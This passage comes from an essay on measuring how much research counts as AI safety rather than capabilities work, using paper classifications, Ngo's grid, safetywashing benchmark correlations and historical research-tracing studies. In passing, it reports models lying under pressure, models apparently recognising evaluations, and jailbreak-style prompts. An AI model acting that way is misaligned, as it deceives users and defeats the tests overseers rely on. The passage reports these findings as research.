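Large language models have since made much of this labour unnecessary, because they can apply a written definition without training examples. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on LessWrong in 2026, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences. The model sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety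 paper one of 17 topics.

The project published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for every paper, so outsiders can look for mistakes. It did not report precision or recall. Researchers could estimate both by classifying a few hundred papers by hand, though human readers would not always agree with each other.

There is no class for applications research, so a paper on finding tumours in breast scans would most likely go under "general capabilities". Comparing the first and last classes would therefore give the kind of misleading ratio that Ngo warned about. The model also classified papers using only what authors wrote about their own work, so describing the same experiment in safety terms may change its label, as it could with keywords.

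### How the safety share moves with the definition

The published counts range from less than 1% to more than 12%:

| Count | What it counted as safety | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2022 | Eight clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning | AI research clusters | Under 1% |
| ETO, 2018–2023 | Broad definition, including bias and explainability | AI articles in English | About 2% |
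| *Real-World Gaps*, 2020 to early 2025 | Safety and reliability | Generative AI papers from selected companies and universities | 12.5% |
| LessWrong, 2019–2026 | 17 topics, without fairness and general reliability | Papers at three conferences | 4.2% |

The ETO figure comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, which found about 45,000 safety articles. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI. This share is high partly because the papers came from leading AI companies and universities, which do far more safety research than the average author of an AI article.

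A narrower definition can produce a higher share if the pool of papers is different. The conference count excludes fairness, which ETO includes, yet its safety percentage is twice ETO's. Much of this gap comes from the different years covered. From 2019 to 2023, safety made up 0.9% of the conference papers, less than half of ETO's figure for roughly the same period. The share reached 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

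The topic list from the conference count lets a reader change the definition and keep everything else the same. All 17 topics together have 2,328 papers, a share of 4.2%. Removing adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and safeguards, which mostly concern attackers and misuse, leaves 1,545 papers and lowers the share to 2.8%. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers. If a funder also removed it as basic science, the share would be 1.6%.

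It is also unclear how much of the growth is new research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had links to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers outside the established safety groups. They may have taken up new problems or started calling their existing work safety research as the subject became popular, and the labels alone can't distinguish the two.

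Even counts from one source may not be comparable over time. ETO attributed 30% of its 45,000 articles from 2018–2023, or about 13,500, to authors at American organisations. For 2019–2024, ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 such articles, although American output grew by 66% over those years. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, so ETO's data or program probably changed as well.

### Ngo's grid

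These counts classify projects by subfield. Ngo, who objects to sorting research by its effects, proposes sorting it by two broader traits.

The first distinction is whether research aims to improve a model's average performance or to prevent its worst behaviour. Most machine-learning research aims to raise the average. Alignment researchers worry more about failures that may be very rare and may happen mainly when a model predicts they won't be noticed. Ngo compares this to computer security. All software engineers could build security into their programs, but doing so takes different skills and seldom happens unless a team makes it a priority.

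The second trait is how far researchers try to understand a model's thinking. Engineers try to make something work, while scientists try to understand it, by studying either the model's behaviour or its "cognition", meaning what goes on inside it. Ngo prefers the study of cognition because two models with different goals can behave identically until one of them has a reason not to. He compares machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists thought that nobody could study mental states scientifically. Psychologists eventually found that they couldn't explain some things, such as language, by stimulus and response alone.

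Together the traits make a grid, with an intermediate column that Ngo calls the pessimistic case:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling (training larger models) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Study of behaviour** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight (helping people supervise work they can't check alone) | AI control (limiting the harm a disobedient model can do) |
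| **Study of cognition** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations (theory of how agents should reason) |

Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top left and alignment research as work near the bottom right, with a spectrum between them. He argues that if nobody can predict what each project will lead to, people have to rely on general principles about which kinds of research are useful. The traits are easier to judge than effects because they concern the work itself. A reader can see whether a paper reports an average score or searches for the rarest failure, and whether the authors looked inside the model.

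Ngo's grid works well in the corners and less well elsewhere. A company that tries to stop its coding agent from ever deleting a customer's files is studying a worst case, but its main reason may be that customers won't buy an agent that does this. Mechanistic interpretability traces a model's internal circuits, while concept-based interpretability looks for ideas that people recognise. Both study cognition, and it isn't obvious from the papers why one should be a column closer to the worst case than the other. Ngo accepts that the placement of each subfield is subjective.

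The grid still relies on some predictions about effects, because they influence the choice of traits. Optimisation science tries to understand how training works, which is a scientific aim, but Ngo does not count it towards alignment because he expects most of it to be useful for designing better training methods. Such a prediction may be easier to make once for a whole field than separately for every grant.

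A funder also has to decide where on the spectrum to set the cutoff. One possible rule requires a project to either target worst cases or study cognition. The table compares this rule with ETO's much broader definition.

| Project | Cost | Meets ETO's definition | Place on Ngo's grid | Targets worst cases or studies cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Preference training | 30 | Yes | Engineering, pessimistic case | No |
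| B Internal circuits | 10 | Yes | Cognition, pessimistic case | Yes |
| C AI critics | 20 | Yes | Behaviour, pessimistic case | No |
| D Defences against bypassing refusals | 10 | Yes | Engineering, worst case | Yes |
| E Practice environments for software | 25 | No | Engineering, average case | No |
| F Theory of generalisation | 5 | Probably | Behaviour, average case | No |
| **Total that qualifies** | **100** | **75** | | **20** |

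Only B and D pass the rule, so alignment research is 20% of the portfolio. Project F counts under ETO's definition because ETO lists generalisation as part of robustness. It would also pass the stricter rule if the team explained generalisation in terms of what happens inside the network.

Moving the line by one column greatly changes how much of the portfolio qualifies. If the pessimistic case were enough, A and C would qualify too, and the total would rise to 70%. If a project had to both target worst cases and study cognition, nothing in the portfolio would qualify. The share of conference papers that qualify also depends heavily on the rule. Interpretability, adversarial robustness, control and agent foundations, the topics that most clearly pass the "either" rule, make up 1.8% of the papers. Agent foundations, the only subfield in Ngo's bottom right corner, has 27 papers, or 0.05%.

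### Old lists and shared methods

Any list of topics goes out of date. In 2022 Toner and Acharya searched for "scalable supervision", but researchers now say "scalable oversight", a topic with 164 papers in the conference count. Their list had no terms for scheming or for tests of dangerous capabilities, which had hardly begun to appear at the conferences. A funder still using that list would miss much of the newest safety research, and a regulator's list of restricted experiments would similarly miss much of the new capabilities research as it aged.

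A subfield can also keep its name while its content changes. Research on adversarial attacks used to be mainly about altered photographs that fooled image classifiers, and it now includes prompts that make a chatbot ignore its developers' rules. Ngo expects it to eventually turn to inputs that make models actively try to cause harm.

Regular revision helps, and NIH experts review the RCDC categories every year, according to *An analysis of the Clinical and Translational Science Award pilot project portfolio*. But each revision makes new figures harder to compare with old ones. Language models reduce this problem by cheaply re-sorting all the old papers under the new definition. A funder could then publish figures under both definitions and show how much of a change came from the revision.

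A better list of topics and methods can't separate safety research from capabilities research when one method serves both. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of "induction heads", small mechanisms inside transformers, the networks behind most language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If "Mrs" came before "Dursley" earlier in a text, the induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". The team argued that induction heads explain much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt, and suggested that understanding such mechanisms could help address safety problems.

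Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used the finding to design an alternative to attention, the part of a transformer that compares words with each other. They wanted to replace it because the computation it requires grows quickly as texts get longer. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, they built a small test based on the behaviour of induction heads and found that existing alternatives did badly on it. They then designed a component, H3, to recall and compare earlier words. A small model that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size.

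On Ngo's grid, the Anthropic study is mechanistic interpretability and the new model is engineering for average performance. Both labels are correct, yet the first project helped with the second within a year. How much it helped is unclear. Fu and colleagues also used an older memory test that did not come from Anthropic's work, and they might have found the same weakness without the Anthropic study. Transformers also remained the standard design for large language models, so the effect on capabilities may have been small. Project B could have a similar effect, and a classifier who knew only its topic and method could not tell how large that effect was.

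## Sorting by measured effect on AI models

A funder can measure a project's effect by testing models with and without its results. If the safety scores rise while the capability scores stay the same, the funder has good evidence that the project is safety research. Often both rise, and the funder then has to judge whether the model is safer than an equally capable model would have been without the project.

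### Improving safety relative to capabilities

In the 2022 paper that contains their self-completed safety sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed giving credit to research that improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. Their premise is that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model may avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if somebody misuses it.

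Researchers who want a better score on a safety test can improve safety alone or build a generally more capable model that also scores higher. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the extra capability in the second case a "capabilities externality". Training on users' preferences is one of their examples, because users prefer smarter models. Another is truthfulness, which combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (confidence that matches accuracy). Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration instead.

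Under this approach, researchers would measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves general capabilities. More cautious researchers can also aim to leave capabilities almost unchanged, which is sometimes possible. For example, more accurate image classifiers generally detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate.

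Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". Taken literally, this would be 1.5 for a project that adds 6 points of safety and 4 of capability, and 0.5 for one that adds 5 and 10. But the ratio is undefined for a project that leaves capabilities unchanged, the kind they most want to encourage. A project that adds 0.2 points of safety and 0.1 of capability would have a ratio of 2, the highest of the three, even though it barely improves safety. A funder therefore needs a different calculation, and has to know how much safety scores rise anyway as models become more capable.

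### The safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated this for dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the authors. Their main results come from 26 open chat models, including versions of Llama, Mixtral, Falcon and Qwen, with between half a billion and 180 billion parameters. They worked in three steps:

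1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread.
2. They reduced each row to a single capability score.
3. They compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark.

The single score is the first principal component from a principal component analysis. It is a weighted sum of a model's 12 benchmark results, with the weights chosen to spread the models' scores as widely as possible. Benchmarks whose results rise and fall with the rest get more weight. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so a single score can capture much of the difference between them. It captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. The largest Mixtral model scored highest, at 4.85,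 and the smallest Qwen model scored lowest, at −7.56, though these numbers only have meaning relative to each other.

For the comparison, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. It runs from 1, when two orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. If no models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Here are five invented models and two invented safety tests:

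| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test 1 | Squared difference | Rank on test 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| **Sum (D)** | | | **2** | | **26** |

With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120. Test 1 has a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, so the more capable models are nearly always the safer ones. Test 2 has a correlation of 1 − 156/120 = −0.3, so the more capable models do slightly worse on it, but five models are far too few to rule out chance.

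Ren and colleagues give correlations as percentages and treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. These are some of their results for safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
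| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer to another model's | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attack text | −28.4% |
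| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in story games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better score on MT-Bench or TruthfulQA, and present the result as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers may describe capabilities work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers.

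Comparing Chatbot Arena's 62.1% correlation with the combined score to the 67.5% average overstates how much Chatbot Arena measures capability, because the 67.5% is the average correlation between single benchmarks, which are all noisier than the combined score. If the combined score captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark should have a correlation of about 84% with it (the square root of 0.708). MT-Bench comes close to that, but users' votes in Chatbot Arena seem to reflect something besides general capability.

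A project on calibration could look like capabilities research or safety research depending on the formula used to measure calibration. Researchers often use the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, and Ren and colleagues found that it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A formula that isolates the calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

Benchmarks with a strong negative correlation to capabilities also require care. Ren and colleagues regard them as hard to use for safetywashing because more capable models do worse on them, but a researcher could get an excellent score on the biosecurity test by making a model worse at everything.

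### Criticisms and newer evidence

All 26 models date from 2024 or earlier. Eight are different sizes of a single model, Qwen1.5, so the study provides less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the authors' forum post summarising their work, argued that the correlations may reflect how companies have built models in the past. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety techniques to apply, so safety could rise with capability without capability being the cause. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for weapons knowledge could turn positive. The commenter added that a company could lower a test's correlation by choosing which models to include.

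One author replied that the correlations do not show causation and depend on the models chosen, but defended them as a practical way to start looking for safety problems that will persist as models improve. The author thought the method made most sense for models built with similar techniques.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, partly confirmed the result using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics and bias tracked capability more closely than they tracked scores on other tests of the same property. Scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour also tracked capability closely, but in the opposite direction. The findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

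In one bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning can look like less bias.

Desai and colleagues also found that safety tests with the same label often rank models differently, which would be a problem even if no safety test tracked capability. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Tests scored by a language model tended to agree with each other whatever they were meant to measure. Funders therefore cannot assume that an improvement on one test of refusal, for example, would show up on another.

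Small samples can also mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared scores on two tests, one of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks and one of whether models recognise harmless behaviour as harmless. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

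Some newer benchmarks separate safety from capability more clearly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy by putting a model under pressure to lie, then asking it neutral questions to find out what it believes. A model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, whether or not the belief is true. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

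*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measured capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had tested as an alignment benchmark. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the most capable models often had lower safety scores on biological risks.

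The 2024 study therefore remains a good warning about particular tests, but funders cannot treat its percentages as fixed. Each new safety test needs its own comparison with capability on current models.

### From benchmarks to projects

Ren and colleagues sort benchmarks, not projects. MT-Bench's 78.7% means that a higher MT-Bench score is weak evidence of a safety gain. It doesn't settle whether project A, the preference training, made its chatbot safer than its new level of capability would suggest. That takes a further step, which can be written as

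adjusted gain = S − b × C

where S is the project's gain in safety, C is its gain in capability, and b is the number of safety points that usually come with one capability point. If b is 0.5, a project that gains 6 points in safety and 4 in capability has an adjusted gain of 6 − 2 = 4. A project that gains 5 in safety and 10 in capability has an adjusted gain of 5 − 5 = 0, because an ordinary improvement in capability would have brought the same safety.

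Researchers would find S and C by testing the same starting model with and without the project's method. They would find b by plotting safety against capability for ordinary models and measuring the slope of the line. They couldn't get b from a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. If safety rose only from 50 to 51 while capability doubled, the correlation could still be 1.

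Researchers in computer vision have used a similar calculation for years. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers on unfamiliar sets of photographs. Classifiers that were more accurate on the usual photographs were nearly always more accurate on the new ones too. The researchers therefore used the trend among ordinary models to predict each classifier's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the usual ones. They subtracted this prediction from the classifier's actual accuracy and called the difference "effective robustness". Most techniques that were supposed to make classifiers robust produced little or no effective robustness.

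The table applies the calculation to the invented portfolio, with invented test results and b = 0.5.

| Project | Cost | Safety gain | Capability gain | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Preference training | 30 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| B Internal circuits | 10 | No changed model to test | | |
| C AI critics | 20 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| D Defences against bypassing refusals | 10 | 7 | −2 | 8 |
| E Practice environments for software | 25 | 1 | 12 | −5 |
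| F Theory of generalisation | 5 | No changed model to test | | |

Only C and D have a positive adjusted gain, so safety research makes up 30 of the 100 units. Another 15 units have no score. D's adjusted gain of 8 is higher than its safety gain of 7 because its defences made the model slightly less capable, and the formula predicts that safety falls when capability does.

The total depends heavily on b. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in people's lives, provides some real differences within model families:

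| Change of model | Capability | Safety from harm | Safety points per capability point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.61 | +0.11 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.58 | +0.05 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.71 | −0.09 | −0.13 |

The three comparisons use only one test, and the models differ in more than capability, but all three rates are well below 0.5. If b were 0.18, project A's adjusted gain would be 3.2, and the safety total would double to 60 units. If b were −0.13, even project E would have a positive adjusted gain, about 2.6, and the total would be 85. E would get this credit for making the model much more capable without the loss of safety that usually follows.

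The adjusted gain should therefore not be the only test. A funder could also limit capability gains, in line with the more cautious advice of Hendrycks and Mazeika. With a limit of 5 points, A and E would fail whatever the value of b, and the safety total would stay at 30 at all the rates above.

Safety itself should also rise. Taori and colleagues require this because a method can beat the line while lowering every score. On one test with video frames, classifiers trained to resist attacks did 6.7 points better on average than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but this training lowered the test score of the standard design they examined by 8.5 points. Similarly, a project that lowered a model's capability by 10 points and its safety by 1 point would have an adjusted gain of −1 + 5 = 4, the same as project C.

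Somebody also has to choose the ordinary models that set the line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows that image classifiers trained on different datasets follow different lines. A company could choose whichever line made its project look best, so the funder should choose the comparison models before seeing any results.

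Small adjusted gains may be noise. If each score has a typical error of 2 points, the adjusted gain has a typical error of about 3.2, because it combines four scores. Project C's gain of 4 would then be hard to distinguish from zero. Running every test four times and averaging the results would halve the error if the errors in each run were independent.

Equal gains in a benchmark score may not be equal improvements either. *AI Benchmarking Has a Y Axis Problem* argues that typical scores can roughly rank models but are very unreliable for comparing the sizes of improvements. Going from 50% to 55% may be much easier than going from 90% to 95%, but the formula gives both gains the same weight.

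For these reasons, funders might prefer to publish the safety and capability gains separately and let readers decide how to weight them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks whole models separately on safety and capabilities. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, the model led the capability rankings but came ninth for safety.

Another dashboard, described in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), lets users count capability itself as a risk. It combines a safety score s and a capability score c as

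s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where the user chooses a weight w between 0 and 1. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 if w is 0, about 57 if w is 0.5, and 40 if w is 1. The people using the score thus have to state how much capability worries them, which a single safety ranking would hide.

### What the tests can miss

Research with an adjusted gain of zero can still matter. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* argues that safety researchers should leave capabilities researchers the problems that shrink as models improve. Its reason is that safety teams may have little compute during a period of very rapid progress, and shouldn't spend it on making models smarter. This is a sensible way to set priorities if the problems will shrink without safety research. But if they shrink because safety researchers keep fixing each new model, stopping the work would bring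 them back. People can also come to harm while they wait for a better model.

A high correlation may also mean the test is poor, as the authors acknowledge. MT-Bench measures how good a model's answers are, so a deceptive model that gave good answers would score well. Project A might have made its chatbot more honest without changing its MT-Bench score.

Some researchers say they have to advance capabilities to study the safety problems of more advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the capabilities they need. Christiano also based his argument on what other people would do, but he argued for going ahead with RLHF.

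Theory and much of interpretability have no score because they produce knowledge rather than a changed model. Ren and colleagues left out research on making models transparent because it had no well-established benchmarks. A funder who paid only for measured gains would neglect interpretability, the largest safety topic in the conference count. Projects B and F should be recorded as "not measured" rather than as having a gain of zero.

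People can also game the tests. Wang and colleagues examined a test in which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score combines precision and recall, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and would score

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

which beats five of the 21 real models, though the program can't tell safe behaviour from unsafe. In another of their tests, a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score on it among 18 models, and some of its apparent safety may be incompetence.

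Safety scores can still be informative after adjusting for capability. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, scores on the test of harmful tasks correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of resistance to prompts that bypass refusals. The two tests should agree because both measure willingness to help with harm, and general knowledge does not explain the correlation. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) similarly reports that safety training made AI agents less vulnerable than growth in capability alone would predict.

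Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Center for AI Safety ranked Claude Opus 4.5 as the safest leading model of late 2025, but Anthropic's audit had found that the model showed some awareness of being evaluated. If a project makes a model better at spotting tests, the model's safety score can rise while its behaviour with real users stays the same. Subtracting the expected gain would not correct this, because the safety score would be wrong. Funders could keep some tests secret and make them resemble ordinary use, but they could not be sure that these tests would fool a very capable model.

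Results also arrive after the funder has paid for the work. For a first grant, S and C are only forecasts, usually made by applicants who want the money. Measured effects are more useful for deciding whether to renew a grant or release later payments. Testing need not take much compute. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, roughly 20 per model, though training a model twice to isolate one project's effect could take far more. Even a careful test covers only the models that exist at the time. The study of induction heads changed no model when it came out, so it would have had no score in 2022, and its contribution to H3 would not have been counted.

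## Sorting by what the research later led to

A funder could wait to see how people use a project's results instead of guessing its effects. The study of induction heads would then get credit for its part in H3. Governments and medical researchers have traced the consequences of research this way since the 1960s, mostly to settle whether public money should go to basic research or to practical problems. Their answers differ enormously, mainly because they looked back over different lengths of time and chose different successes to explain.

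### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and in the mid-1960s it wanted to know whether this had produced better weapons. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) reports on 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers spent about three months on each. They worked backwards:

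1. They compared the new system with the one it replaced and listed the science and technology that only the new one used.
2. They asked the engineers where each new idea had come from, then put the same question to the people the engineers named, until they reached the originators.
3. They recorded each contribution as an "event", meaning a novel idea together with the work that first tested it.

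The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. In 98% of the scientific events, the work was connected with an identifiable practical need. Only one or two of the 710 events came from undirected research, done purely to extend knowledge.

The method made that result likely. The teams generally traced technology back only to 1945 or to the development of the older system, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's article on the same project, reports that only 10% of the innovations behind the improved weapons existed when engineers designed the older ones 10 to 20 years earlier. But a team that lists only what the older weapon lacked will naturally find recent work. Fewer than 16% of the technological events drew on science from after 1935. Many of the others applied nineteenth-century theory, so the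 physicists who developed it got no credit.

The project also gave equal weight to every event that contributed to a weapon, so the transistor counted no more than a better way of welding aluminium. The project's director defended this by pointing out that a transistor would be little use in a missile's computer if the other parts were still large and heavy. That is true of the missile, but it doesn't make the two discoveries equally important to the world.

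Other parts of the study were more careful. Two teams separately investigated the Mark 46 torpedo, and the larger of their two sets of events included about 90% of the smaller. The sets also had much the same mix of funders, research organisations and costs. This shows that different people could apply the method consistently, though both teams had the same cutoff date and would have missed the same older science. The final report warns against drawing any conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research. It says practical research reached weapons after about nine years, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

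Politicians didn't wait for these warnings. In 1966, the year the interim findings came out, President Lyndon Johnson said that a great deal of basic research had been done and that the time had come "to zero in on the targets".

### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research in American universities, had an obvious interest in a different answer. It commissioned a study from a research institute in Chicago and worked closely with the researchers. The resulting study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), follows five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping molecules in frozen gas so that chemists can study them.

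Some of the tracings reach back to the 1850s. The one for ferrites starts with research on crystals in 1895, runs through work on telephones, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events were "non-mission" research, done without a practical goal. This research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

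For an innovation of 1960, that peak would fall between 1930 and 1940, before Hindsight's usual starting point. Suppose an innovation depended on ten events, seven of them non-mission research, and five of those seven happened more than 20 years earlier. Tracing all ten events would give a non-mission share of 70%. Tracing back only 20 years would leave out those five and give a share of two out of five, or 40%.

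The shorter period therefore explains a good part of the disagreement but probably not all of it, since 40% is still far from Hindsight's result of almost nothing. The choice of cases also matters. Hindsight looked at improvements to existing kinds of weapon, while TRACES looked at new kinds of invention, two of its five being tools for scientists. The definitions differed too, since Hindsight classed demonstrating a new concept as technology, while TRACES might have classed it as non-mission research.

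Neither set of cases was a random sample. Hindsight's organisers chose a balance of equipment types, and the other study's five innovations are too few to represent technology in general. Averaging the two results would be a mistake, and so would treating the study that looked further back as the correct one. Looking further back will nearly always turn up more basic research, because practical work builds on older science, and there is no natural place to stop.

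### Key papers in heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, thought it was wrong to base medical policy on a study of weapons. In 1976 they published their own study, which traced the research behind the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. About 40 physicians proposed advances, and another 40 to 50 specialists voted on them. With the help of 144 consultants, Comroe and Dripps then identified 137 "essential bodies of knowledge" behind the ten advances and chose 529 key papers. They reported that 62% of the papers described basic research.

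The figure depends on an unusual definition. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if the investigators tried to find the mechanism behind what they observed, even if they were hoping to treat a disease. Their count has 567 entries, because some papers fit more than one category:

| Type of research | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, with no clinical aim | 209 | 37% |
| Basic, with a clinical aim | 141 | 25% |
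| Other clinical studies | 120 | 21% |
| Reviews, and development of equipment or techniques | 97 | 17% |

Under the Frascati definition, only the 37% with no clinical aim would count as basic research. The other 25% looks more like work in Pasteur's quadrant. The results also depended on which advances were chosen. By their count, 56% of the key papers on new diagnostic methods had no clinical aim, compared with 16% of those on preventing polio.

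Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study in the field of newborn care and concluded that it was not repeatable, reliable or valid as reported. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the physicians, how they counted the votes or whether two people classified each paper. They also had outside reviewers pick key papers from each list. The reviewers picked an average of 8.4 per list, compared with 6.7 for Comroe and Dripps, but Comroe and Dripps didn't report how often the two groups picked the same papers.

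A deeper problem was deciding what counts as essential. Doctors now give steroids to women at risk of giving birth early, because the drugs help the baby's lungs mature. Researchers had known about this effect for years, but doctors adopted the treatment widely only after somebody combined the results of earlier trials. The statistical method for doing so was therefore essential to the advance. If statistics counts, it is hard to see why the engineering behind hospital equipment shouldn't, and the list of essential knowledge then has no clear limit.

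Grant and colleagues replaced expert judgement with a mechanical rule. They surveyed more than 1,700 people who worked in newborn care to identify the leading advances, and chose five to study. For each, they collected papers from 1995–99, listed the works those papers cited, and kept the most-cited 5%. They repeated this twice, which gave them four generations of papers. For artificial surfactant, a substance that stops a premature baby's lungs from collapsing, 321 papers from 1995–99 cited 5,402 different works, of which they kept 306.

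They then classified each paper by its journal, so that anything in Nature was basic and anything in the British Medical Journal was clinical. In the oldest generation, basic research ranged from 2% of papers for ultrasound to 23% for steroids, far below 62%. (Their summary gives the top of the range as 21%, but their own table has 23%.)

This method has a different weakness. Many of the oldest papers appeared in journals with no classification, and the percentages count all of these as not basic. Leaving them out changes the results a good deal:

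| Advance | Basic share of all oldest papers | Basic share of those with a classification |
|---|---|---|
| Steroids before birth | 23% | 37% |
| Artificial surfactant | 21% | 39% |
| Mechanical ventilation | 18% | 28% |
| Feeding by drip | 4% | 9% |
| Ultrasound | 2% | 3% |

The figures also depend on stopping at four generations, which covered between 13 and 21 years. For surfactant, the basic share rose from 8% in the newest generation to 21% in the oldest, so adding a fifth or sixth generation might have raised it further. An expert who checked the newest papers on steroids found that 20% of them were irrelevant. Grant and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and warned against overinterpreting the results. Their study is stronger evidence that the 62% figure is unreliable than that the true figure is low.

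### Following grants forwards

All of these studies start from a success and look for its causes, so a funder can't use them to estimate how likely a new project is to succeed. Suppose 30 of 1,000 basic projects and 20 of 100 applied projects each produce a useful result. Someone tracing those 50 results backwards would find that 60% came from basic research and might recommend more of it. But only 3% of the basic projects produced a useful result, compared with 20% of the applied ones.

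Grant and colleagues suggested starting with the research and tracing what it later led to. Large databases have since made this possible. Scientists name their grants in their papers, and patents cite papers, so software can link a grant to the patents that drew on the research it funded.

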